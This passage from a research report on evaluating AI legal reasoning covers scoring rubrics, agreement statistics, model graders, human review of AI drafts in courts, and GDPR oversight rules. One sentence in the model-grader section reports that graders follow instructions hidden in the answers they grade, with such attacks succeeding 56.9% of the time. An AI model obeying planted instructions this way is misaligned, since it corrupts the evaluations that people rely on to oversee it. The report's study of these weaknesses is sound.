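2. gives evidence of the word's ordinary meaning;
3. gives evidence of the rule's purpose;
4. explains why one argument should prevail over the other;
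5. applies the chosen reading to a small child's bicycle.

An answer earns no point on this list for concluding that the bicycle is allowed or that it is banned. Nagl recommends crediting arguments over bare results, partly because German law forbids examiners to mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued.

Such a rubric needs rules for answers that follow different lines of reasoning. Suppose whether a bicycle is a vehicle carries four points, and whether the child qualifies for a permit carries six. A memorandum that argues well that a bicycle is not a vehicle never reaches the permit question. Marking it out of ten would penalize a sound argument, but marking it out of four would give full marks for less work. The expert has to choose a rule before scoring starts. A similar problem arises when an answer gets the first question wrong. Nagl's solution is to judge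 the later steps by the answer's own earlier decision, so that it doesn't lose marks twice for one mistake.

A memorandum that applies a repealed by-law might still meet four of the five criteria, so the expert should also list in advance the errors that cap the score. Scorers agree more easily on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales, but with yes-or-no criteria, half a sentence about the rule's purpose may earn the same point as a careful proof of it.

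### Turning judgments into rubrics

Writing a rubric by hand for every case takes a lot of expert time. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used a language model to extract rubrics from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments, and called the resulting dataset LEGIT. Each judgment becomes a tree with the plaintiff's claim at the top and, below it, the issues the parties disputed and the court's conclusion on each.

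In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy claimed payment for a death. They had to show that it resulted from a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Whether the cause was external depended in turn on whether the man had choked or had died of an existing medical condition. A model received the facts and the claim, and had to predict the court's order and give reasons. Its score out of ten was

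$$5o+2\,\frac{c}{N}+3\,\frac{k}{N}$$

where $o$ is 1 if the model predicted the right order and 0 if it didn't, $N$ is the number of issues below the top of the tree, $c$ the number that the answer covers, and $k$ the number on which it also reaches the court's conclusion. An answer that predicts the right order, covers six of eight issues and gets four of them right scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5, or 8. The best of the twelve models, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71, but the test did not include any model released since 2025.

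Two independent groups of Korean lawyers scored answers to 44 of the problems. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The GPT and Gemini models that Lee and colleagues used as graders agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, while a small Gemma model agreed with them at only 0.20. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored answers higher than the lawyers did because it sometimes treated similar legal concepts as the same one. Even with the full judgment available, model graders agreed with one another less when they gave the whole answer a single mark from 0 to 10 than when they went through it issue by issue.

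The lawyers agreed closely on the fairly narrow question of whether an answer matches what the court wrote. A good argument that nobody raised in court earns no marks, and an answer that departs from the court on an open point loses marks. The agreement figure also covers the total score, half of which depends on the order, so there is less room for disagreement about the reasoning. Lee and colleagues excluded cases in which the judge had discretion over the result, and lawyers would probably have agreed less on those.

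### Scoring single statements of law

In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) scored legal propositions, which are single statements of what the law is, for example that a European Union measure imposes a general duty on a state to carry out a criminal sentence forwarded by another state. They developed their rubric with legal experts, starting from interviews with two law professors. A scorer first checks that the proposition meets three requirements, including that it states a norm and not a fact. The scorer then rates qualities such as conciseness, generality and fidelity to the source from 1 to 3, and gives an overall mark.

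Two models each wrote a proposition for each of 50 paragraphs from ten decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law scored the 100 propositions. They judged 95 valid and gave an average overall mark of 2.5 out of 3. Propositions from five well-established cases averaged 2.66, compared with 2.35 for those from five recent ones. The models may have drawn on discussions of the older cases in their training data, but the recent decisions may also be harder to summarise.

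The marks given by the model GPT-OSS, which had written half of the propositions, agreed closely with both experts' marks when it followed the rubric step by step, and somewhat less closely when it gave only an overall mark. But its marks did not differ significantly between the old and recent cases. The two other model graders gave every proposition full marks.

The two experts' agreement was 0.96 on Gwet's AC1. Xu and colleagues chose this measure over the more common Cohen's kappa because nearly all the marks were high, which can make kappa very low even when raters agree.

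### How kappa works

Suppose two scorers read 100 answers and mark whether each contains a required step. Each scorer marks 98 answers as containing it, and they agree on 96 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.96, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both scorers kept their habits but chose the answers at random. They would both say "present" 0.98 × 0.98 of the time and both say "absent" 0.02 × 0.02 of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.9608. This gives

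$$\kappa=\frac{0.96-0.9608}{1-0.9608}\approx-0.02$$

Kappa is slightly below zero because each scorer marked two answers as missing the step, but they never marked the same one. In all 96 agreements, both marked the step as present. A reviewer mainly wants to know whether scorers can recognise a missing step, and these results give no evidence that these two can.

Four doubtful answers are also too few to show that the graders can't agree on when the step is missing. If they had picked one answer in common, they would have agreed on 98 answers and kappa would have risen to about 0.49. If the step had been missing from half the answers, agreement on 96 would have given a kappa of 0.92.

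Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is about 0.96 for the original two scorers. The same marks therefore look almost perfect on one measure and worthless on the other. A high AC1 can't show that scorers recognise faults when there are hardly any to find. In *LP-Eval*, all five invalid propositions failed because they did not state a norm, a criterion on which the experts often disagreed.

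Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two scorers. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle rating scales, where 2 against 5 is a larger disagreement than 4 against 5. It is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected if the same scores were paired at random. Researchers commonly look for an alpha above 0.67.

### Free expression at the Strasbourg court

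Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows some restrictions. The European Court of Human Rights examines a complaint in four steps. It asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether the interference pursued a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. In the last step, the court usually weighs the restriction against its benefits.

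*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 30 Article 10 cases published since April 2025. For each case, the model received the facts and national law as the judgment set them out, and a list of the precedents the court had cited. It had to write an assessment and predict whether the court would find a violation. One of the three prompts didn't mention the four steps, and another included an expert's description of them. For the third, the model first worked out the steps from the court's official guide to Article 10.

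Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, scored answers for 22 of the cases. Each student saw the court's reasoning next to two of the model's three answers. They marked whether each step was present, rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5 (or 0 if it was missing), and rated how concise the whole answer was.

| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
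| No description of the steps | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's description | About 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Steps inferred from the guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

The model almost always followed the four steps, even without instructions. The expert's description led to fuller reasoning but not to better predictions. The court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" would have been right 77% of the time. The best result was correct in only one more case.

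Raina and colleagues call the model's analysis structurally complete but shallow. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the model discussed lawfulness at length but concluded only that the facts strongly supported a finding of unlawfulness. It should have found a violation at that point instead of going on to the next step. It also relied on a lower court's ruling, which Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned. On necessity, it missed that prison staff can't reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, the practical point that persuaded the Strasbourg court.

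The students' average scores, around 4 out of 5, don't suggest shallow work, so the criticism rests mainly on close comparisons like this one. Some of those comparisons also put the model at a disadvantage. In *Tergek*, for example, the Strasbourg court knew from the parties' submissions that nobody disputed the legal basis of the interference, but the model had not seen those submissions.

The comprehensiveness of the reasoning had almost no relation to whether the prediction was right ($r$ = 0.08). Answers with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness, and the others averaged 4.20. This is weak evidence of no relation. Even 60 independent scores would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.18 to 0.33, and these 60 came from only 22 cases. The assembly cases that Engel and colleagues studied, from the same court, showed a weak positive relation.

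### What the students' alpha of 0.09 means

The students' comprehensiveness scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present, but kappa was only 0.14. Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha and kappa to scores crowding at the top of the scale, as in the example of the 98 answers, and conclude that the students agreed well.

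The first half of this explanation is right, but the second goes too far. Two people who chose between 4 and 5 by coin toss would always be within one point of each other. An alpha of 0.09 means the students disagreed 91% as much as they would have if their scores had been paired at random. If one student gave an answer a 4 and another student gave a different answer a 5, a reader could therefore infer very little about which answer was better. The averages are more informative, since all three students ranked the prompts in the same order.

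Three models also scored the answers. They agreed with each other on comprehensiveness (alpha of 0.41) much more than the students did. But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues infer that the models share a scoring pattern of their own and can't replace people.

The students' inconsistency complicates this comparison, because nobody can agree closely with an erratic standard. If alpha stands for the reliability of one student's scores, and the students' errors are independent, even a perfect grader should correlate with the average of three students at only about

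$$\sqrt{\frac{3\alpha}{1+2\alpha}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.27}{1.18}}\approx0.48$$

This estimate is rough, but it makes GPT-5.5's 0.33 look less poor. The result is a good reason not to mistake agreement among models for accuracy. It can't show how accurate the models are, because that would require more consistent human scores.

The study has other limits. It covers one article of the Convention and one model, and its scorers were students. About half of the cases appeared before GPT-5.4's training data ended, so the model may have seen some of them. The facts came from the finished judgments, where the court may have described them in a way that fits its decision.

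### Model graders elsewhere

Model graders have made much larger errors when a single mistake should have decided the grade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded three AI-written judgments from the exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. Although it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three. GPT-4o praised their logic and use of legal provisions, but the committee found serious weaknesses in both.

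Newer models have done better with ordinary exam scripts. Nagl reports a test on 205 student scripts from four American law-school exams, in which GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with a simple prompt. A high correlation shows that the model ranks scripts much as the professor does, but it would be just as high if every grade were three points too generous. That error doesn't matter for a ranking, but it could matter a lot when deciding whether a draft is good enough to use.

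A model grader can also follow instructions hidden in the answer it is grading. Nagl cites an experiment in which such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time against graders that used rubrics.

### Blind preferences

Experts can also compare two answers and choose the better one, instead of scoring each. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) tried this with 16 American law professors in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. The professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind students ask in a contracts course. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered them too, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

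AI answers won 75.33% of these comparisons on average, and the models did about as well as the best professor. Salinas and colleagues also had the professors flag harmful answers, such as ones that might mislead a student. The professors flagged 3.53% of the AI answers and 12.06% of the answers written by other professors.

Hiding who wrote an answer matters because a label can change an expert's opinion of it. In an experiment in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students generally preferred a longer document to a shorter one, but rated the longer one lower when it was labelled as AI-written and the shorter one as human-written. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the professors saw no labels, and the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. Neither prejudice against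 AI nor a preference for long answers can easily explain the result, though the professors may still have recognised some AI answers by their style.

The study is good evidence that professors preferred these AI answers to their colleagues' answers. It doesn't show why, and a preference can't show that an answer is right, since both answers may contain the same mistake. The harm flags help with this, but professors could flag only the faults they noticed. The study also tested short explanations for students, whereas a reader of a court filing needs to know whether each case exists and supports the point. Someone comparing two answers side by side may never look the cases up.

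Comparisons may be better than rubrics at finding the stronger of two answers. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys judged AI answers that the researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. According to Nagl, the attorneys' comparisons had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15. But the stronger answers were better in every respect, which made them easy to prefer, whereas in practice one memorandum may have better authorities and another may apply the law better. Even the preferred memorandum may not be good enough for a lawyer to sign.

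### Scoring outcomes or reasons

Predicted outcomes are much easier to score than reasoning. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that the difficulty of evaluating a legal tool depends largely on how easily people can identify the correct answer. Once courts have decided the cases, a program can compare thousands of predictions with the actual results. Two researchers who do this will get the same score, and the style of the writing won't affect it. A client who only wants to know whether to settle may care only about the outcome.

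Outcome scores can still make a model look better than it is, as the 77% for always answering "violation" shows. Researchers can address this by also reporting the score for always giving the same answer, or by choosing equal numbers of cases won and lost. Lucky guesses are harder to deal with, because a model that guesses between two possible answers will be right about half the time. When an answer is wrong, the outcome also doesn't show where the reasoning failed. If the law is unsettled, a model may also be marked wrong for a result that another court would have reached.

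Yu, Huang and Shao, in *Structured Evaluation of Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, divided six Taiwanese exam questions on family and inheritance law into 68 smaller ones, most of which asked for a number or a yes or no. They marked a correct answer as wrong if the model had misidentified a family relationship or an heir's place in the order of inheritance. This catches many lucky guesses and leaves little to the scorer's judgment. It works well for inheritance, where the law fixes each step, but would help less with a question such as whether a restriction on prisoners' mail is necessary in a democratic society.

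Scoring reasons takes more work, and the Strasbourg study shows how unreliable the scores can be. Training helps with some kinds of scoring. For *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, students labelled Chinese insider-trading decisions. They had two weeks of training, had to match a professor's labels on 95% of a trial set, and reached an alpha of 0.832. But they were recording the steps of a decision, such as dates and transactions, which is easier than rating the quality of an argument.

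Checking predictions against the outcomes of a large, balanced set of cases is the better test for a tool that only predicts results. If a tool drafts legal documents, its reasons need to be scored, because a person will sign them and a court may rely on them, whether or not they produced the tool's answer. Lawyers rarely have either kind of score for the tools they use. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) finds that New York's court guidance calls for error rates that nobody has supplied.

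Evaluations that score both the court's order and the issues should report the two scores separately. In LEGIT, a model gets 5 out of 10 if it guesses the right order without discussing any issues, and also if it gets every issue right but names the wrong order. A lawyer could correct the second draft in a minute but would have to write the first from scratch.

### When experts disagree

A low alpha can mean either that the scorers made mistakes or that the law gave them reason to differ. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) could separate the two in Thailand. Three examiners each gave the same 15 bar-exam answers a score out of ten, using the official grading rules and a model solution. Their alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions, but −0.34 on the five answers to the third, which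 means that they disagreed on those five more than chance would predict.

That question concerned a company director's authority. Some candidates reached the right result but cited only the general section of the code, not the exception for people acting in good faith, which decided the point. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points, and the other two gave 6 to 8. All three had read the answers correctly but disagreed about how many points to deduct for the omission, which the grading rules didn't specify.

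Of 26 models that graded the same answers, 22 scored in or near the majority's range and none consistently matched the strict examiner. A benchmark designer who chooses the model grader closest to the experts' average would therefore exclude the strict examiner's view without noticing. That view is reasonable because a lawyer who overlooks the decisive exception may get the next case wrong.

A score sheet can preserve this information if each scorer works alone at first and writes down the passage and the legal proposition behind every mark. The scorers then compare their notes wherever the marks differ. For the memorandum on the child's bicycle, they might find three kinds of disagreement:

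| Reason for the difference | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A scorer misread the text | One scorer missed the by-law's definition on page 4 | Correct the mark |
| The criterion is unclear | The scorers disagree on whether an unsupported statement of purpose counts | Rewrite the criterion and rescore every answer |
| The law is open | Each scorer cites authority for a different reading of "vehicle" | Keep both marks and the authorities |

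The sheet also needs separate entries for "not met", "not applicable" and "uncertain", because a blank could mean any of them. Both original marks should stay on record after the discussion. If the scorers replace them with an agreed mark before calculating alpha, they will measure how well they settled their differences, and the figure will greatly overstate their original agreement.

When a legal question is open, researchers testing a model grader can accept either mark as correct. Nagl cites a study in which graders performed up to 31% worse when researchers had selected them by forcing each item into a single label. But scorers may be too quick to call a question open, since almost any position has some authority behind it. A third lawyer should check whether the authorities both scorers relied on bind the court and are still good law. If one scorer relied on an overruled case, the disagreement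 came from that scorer's error.

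## How judges and lawyers perform when they review AI output

Agreement between scorers shows whether people apply the same standard. A court that relies on human review also needs to know how many errors the reviewer finds. The best available evidence comes from experiments on related tasks, such as checking debt claims with an AI assistant, but the experiments differ in what they measure.

### Catches, false alarms, time and influence

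A reviewer's catch rate is the share of materially flawed drafts that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer flags. If an AI tool writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a material error, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 30 flawed drafts and 95 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
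| Material error | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Twenty errors get through, and only 30 of the 125 flags are right. If $b$ is the share of drafts with an error, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{cb}{cb+f(1-b)}=\frac{0.6\times0.05}{0.6\times0.05+0.1\times0.95}=0.24$$

The share of flags that are correct falls as the tool makes fewer errors. If only ten of the 1,000 drafts contained an error, the same reviewer would catch six and raise 99 false alarms. A reviewer who is wrong about nearly every flag may well stop flagging.

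Overall accuracy can be misleading here, as it can with predicted outcomes. The reviewer in the example judges 885 drafts correctly, but a person who approved all 1,000 without reading them would judge 950 correctly.

At ten minutes a draft, the reviewer would spend about 167 hours on the 1,000 drafts, or five and a half hours for each error caught.

A draft can also change what the reviewer thinks. To measure this, researchers can ask two groups of lawyers to decide the same question, one after reading a draft and the other without one. Suppose 40% of lawyers who see no draft think that a bicycle is a vehicle under the park rule, but 65% do after reading a draft that argues for it. The draft may have made a good argument. But if a draft for the other side moves lawyers just as far the other way, the outcome in many cases depends on which side the tool argues for.

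### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

A court can enter a default judgment when the defendant never responds to a claim. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to point out a missing document. The county's Superior Court sends up to 30,000 requests for these judgments to its staff each year. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and have to check more than a dozen requirements.

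In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. In 4% of the cases, a defect such as an expired time limit should have prevented judgment. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% the company should have had to correct its papers first. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had a defect of the most serious kind and the court had rejected none of them, so even imperfect AI review could improve on the court's.

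The researchers then built an assistant using GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds relevant quotes and tables in the case file and discards any that a program can't locate in the original. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives a short explanation with links to the passages.

To test it, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them access to the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 12.8 seconds, or about a quarter. Both differences were statistically significant. The catch and false-alarm rates give more detail:

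| Defect | Reviews with the defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Needs an amended complaint | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

For the most serious defects, the assistant's main benefit was fewer false alarms. About one in five flags from unaided students was right, compared with about one in three from students with the assistant. The catch rate rose from eight to nine out of 11, which is hardly evidence of an improvement, because a group with a true catch rate of eight out of 11 (73%) would catch at least nine about 40% of the time by chance.

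Some of the assistant's recommendations were wrong, so the students also had to check them. They caught most of the mistakes but accepted some in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Students with the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, and two points less accurate on the seventh. Worledge and colleagues found that the students' overall advantage over the assistant was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI helped people, but much weaker evidence that people improved on the AI, which is what a court relying on human oversight needs to know.

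The students were new to this work, but they had a checklist and more than twice as much time per case as the court's attorneys. When a student ran out of time, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied, so the unaided group may have missed some defects because they read slowly rather than because they judged poorly. The reference answers came from trained law students, who agreed only moderately on some requirements before the researchers took a majority vote.

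The requirements also mostly concerned facts in the file, such as the date of the last payment, so a student could check the assistant's answer by opening one page. A reviewer cannot check an argument about the meaning of "vehicle" by looking it up in the file.

### An experiment without AI mistakes

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), a Harvard discussion paper, tested how AI affects the speed and quality of reading. In early 2022, 206 students from nine American law schools each read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some AI highlighting in the text, some both and some neither. The highlighting was darkest on the words that had most influenced the model's summary.

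Students with only the highlighting finished in just under 16 minutes on average, compared with 22 minutes for students without AI. The summary alone made no difference to the time. Average accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups, with no significant difference between them.

Nielsen and colleagues also asked the students whether the plaintiff should win, to test whether the AI changed their views. One summary stated as fact that the defendant had discriminated against the plaintiff because of his race, although a complaint only makes allegations. This error could have helped the plaintiff. They found no effect of either kind of AI help on the students' ratings, but with only about 50 students in each group, they could have missed a small one.

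The experiment did not test whether students catch AI errors. Two attorneys rated summaries of 100 complaints, and the researchers used only complaints from the 58 whose summaries both attorneys rated ready to publish. Neither attorney gave that rating to nine of the summaries. A student who trusted the AI completely therefore risked few errors, and the equal accuracy across groups can't show how students would have handled one of the nine bad summaries. A one-sentence summary also influences a reader much less than a finished memorandum could.

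### Judges with a chatbot in Pakistan

The largest experiment with working judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received a chatbot called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it;
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law;
- 182 received only the general course.

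JudgeGPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and retrieved passages from about 128,000 Pakistani judicial opinions and 943 statutes. The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments. The instructors warned judges about invented citations and had them practise checking answers against the sources.

Judges given access to the tool and targeted training submitted about 212 more prompts than the group without access, while judges given access and only the general course submitted about 25 more. The targeted training also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and ask fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

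In about a fifth of all prompts, judges still handed over substantive work, for example by asking JudgeGPT to assess the right decision or write the reasoning with little input from them. The chat logs record these requests but not how carefully the judges checked the answers.

Mehmood and colleagues also estimated the effect on the number of cases resolved. Court records gave totals only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who were in the first group to receive the tool and targeted training. A district with about 20% of its judges in this group resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than a district with none, an increase of 6.3% over the average. The comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the training's, and it covers only one year after the first judges received access.

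The judges had little time for checking. On average, they decided 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or about 37 minutes per case. Faster work could free time for careful review, or it could mean that judges review less. Judges with JudgeGPT did not report longer hours or a heavier workload, but that doesn't show whether they reviewed more or less carefully.

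The researchers measured the quality of decisions only indirectly, through appeals. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% for the same 20-point increase in the share of trained judges. Appeals are a weak measure because a party may not notice an error or may lack the money to challenge it. The number of reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect meaningful figures to take several years.

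The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that each judge had written before and after the experiment began. The model chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample without knowing which opinion in each pair came later. Their combined assessment matched the model's choice 70.6% of the time, close to the 73.0% agreement between the two lawyers.

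This is some evidence that the opinions did not get worse. But the later opinions of judges with access contained more text that a detector classified as AI-written, and a GPT model may prefer the style of a related model. The 70.6% agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements mostly favoured AI-assisted opinions. The judges submitted the opinions through their courses, so the opinions may not be typical of their work. Nobody planted errors in JudgeGPT's answers or counted how many real errors reached a judgment, so the experiment does not show how often judges catch errors.

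### The disagreement over automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the same output would get from another source. Researchers disagree about how serious it is, partly because they have studied different people doing different tasks.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts. These scores estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. The review found that scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and that judges often override them. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no recommendation. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores on sentencing declined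 over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence in this research that judges rely too much on the scores.

However, frequent overrides don't show that judges review the scores well. The review describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they made good use of information about violent charges and aggravating circumstances. Others overrode the algorithm in the wrong cases and did worse. They were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

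The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. It cites, for example, a trial in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran this trial with online workers. Participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had prepared but presented as an AI's. Participants had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, and some also had to enter the right figure for any they marked incorrect.

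Participants who had to enter the right figure missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the missed errors but not the drop in false alarms. Missing more errors in exchange for fewer false alarms might be acceptable for routine correspondence, but it is a bad trade for a court filing, where a missed error can do far more harm than an unnecessary check.

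The trial also had no group that saw the same suggestions attributed to a person, so Beck and colleagues can't show that participants were more trusting because the figures came from an AI. People may be just as reluctant to correct a colleague's figures when it means more work. Participants who were more favourable towards AI missed more errors than sceptics, which is better evidence of automation bias. But the researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, and more than half of the participants had not answered the survey about them.

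A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People whose first three AI-suggested figures were wrong were not clearly better at catching later errors than people whose first three were right.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two digits in the wrong order, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, they caught only 31%. Lawyers would know the rules of their task better than online workers, so these rates don't transfer directly. The pattern is still worrying for legal review, because a misapplied law may look normal even to a reviewer who would easily spot a wrong page number.

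An average catch rate can hide this difference. Suppose the 50 errors in the earlier example consist of 25 slips and 25 misapplied rules, and the reviewer catches 82% of the slips and 31% of the misapplied rules. The reviewer would catch about 28 of the 50 errors, or 57%, which is close to the 60% in the example. But about 17 of the 22 missed errors would be misapplied rules.

Differences between reviewers may explain part of the disagreement about automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it had experts do tasks that matched their own work. Five of the nine that found it used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. Judges have both expertise and a stake in their decisions, which is a reason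 to expect less automation bias from them than from these online workers.

### From risk scores to written reasons

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document generation out of their review, and its findings may not apply to drafts. A judge who sees a risk score still has to decide the case, whereas a draft judgment already contains a conclusion, a selection of facts and authorities, and the wording of the decision. A judge can usually depart from a score without much extra work, but rejecting a draft may mean writing a new one. In the emissions trial, even having to type in a single figure reduced corrections.

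Judges may also resist a risk score because they already have views about leniency. Nielsen and colleagues make this point in comparing risk scores with their own reading task, where the students had little reason to disagree with the AI beforehand. A judge reviewing a memorandum on an unfamiliar point of tax law may be more like those students. Reviewers who have no view of their own can't compare it with the draft's conclusion until they do some research.

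Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. Explanations that helped people check the evidence could have the opposite effect, which is why Worledge's team built its assistant around quotes from the case file. A legal draft usually contains both kinds of explanation, so its effect may depend on whether the reviewer opens the cited sources or just reads the argument.

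Prose could also be easier to review than a score. A risk score of 6 gives a judge little to check, whereas a judge who spots an invented case in a draft can go on to find other errors. This advantage is smaller when the draft misreads real authorities or omits facts that would have raised doubts, because those errors are less visible in the text.

To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to give lawyers AI-written memoranda with known errors and count how many errors they catch. For comparison, some lawyers would need to read the same memoranda labelled as a colleague's work, and others to answer the legal question without a draft. None of the experiments described here did this, so the 60% catch rate in the example is an assumption.

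### Perceived fairness

Many people object to a machine deciding a legal case, and courts may hope that adding a human reviewer will answer the objection. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether it does in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say.

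People see decisions by a machine as less fair than decisions by a human judge. In the experiments, giving a human the final say removed this difference overall, even when the human barely examined the machine's recommendation. The difference disappeared among White and conservative participants but only shrank among Black liberals, so a court can't assume that a human reviewer will reassure everyone equally.

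Perceived fairness has some value, since courts depend on people accepting their decisions. But it is not evidence that a review works, because the fairness ratings barely depended on how thorough the review was. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 drafts in the example without reading them would let through all 50 errors, and much of the public might consider the process as fair as one in which the reviewer caught 30 of them.

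## What laws and court rules require of the human reviewer

Legislators and courts have written several tests for whether a human review counts. Most concern the reviewer's authority and knowledge, and few explain how to examine a legal argument.

### When a human step is only nominal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and laws that authorise it. An organisation can avoid the article by having a person make the decision, so how much the article protects people depends on what that person has to do.

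Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who may correct the spelling of an AI draft but not its conclusion would fail this test. So would a judge who reads only the draft, because the relevant data are in the case file.

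In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on human review may therefore need records of what the reviewers did.

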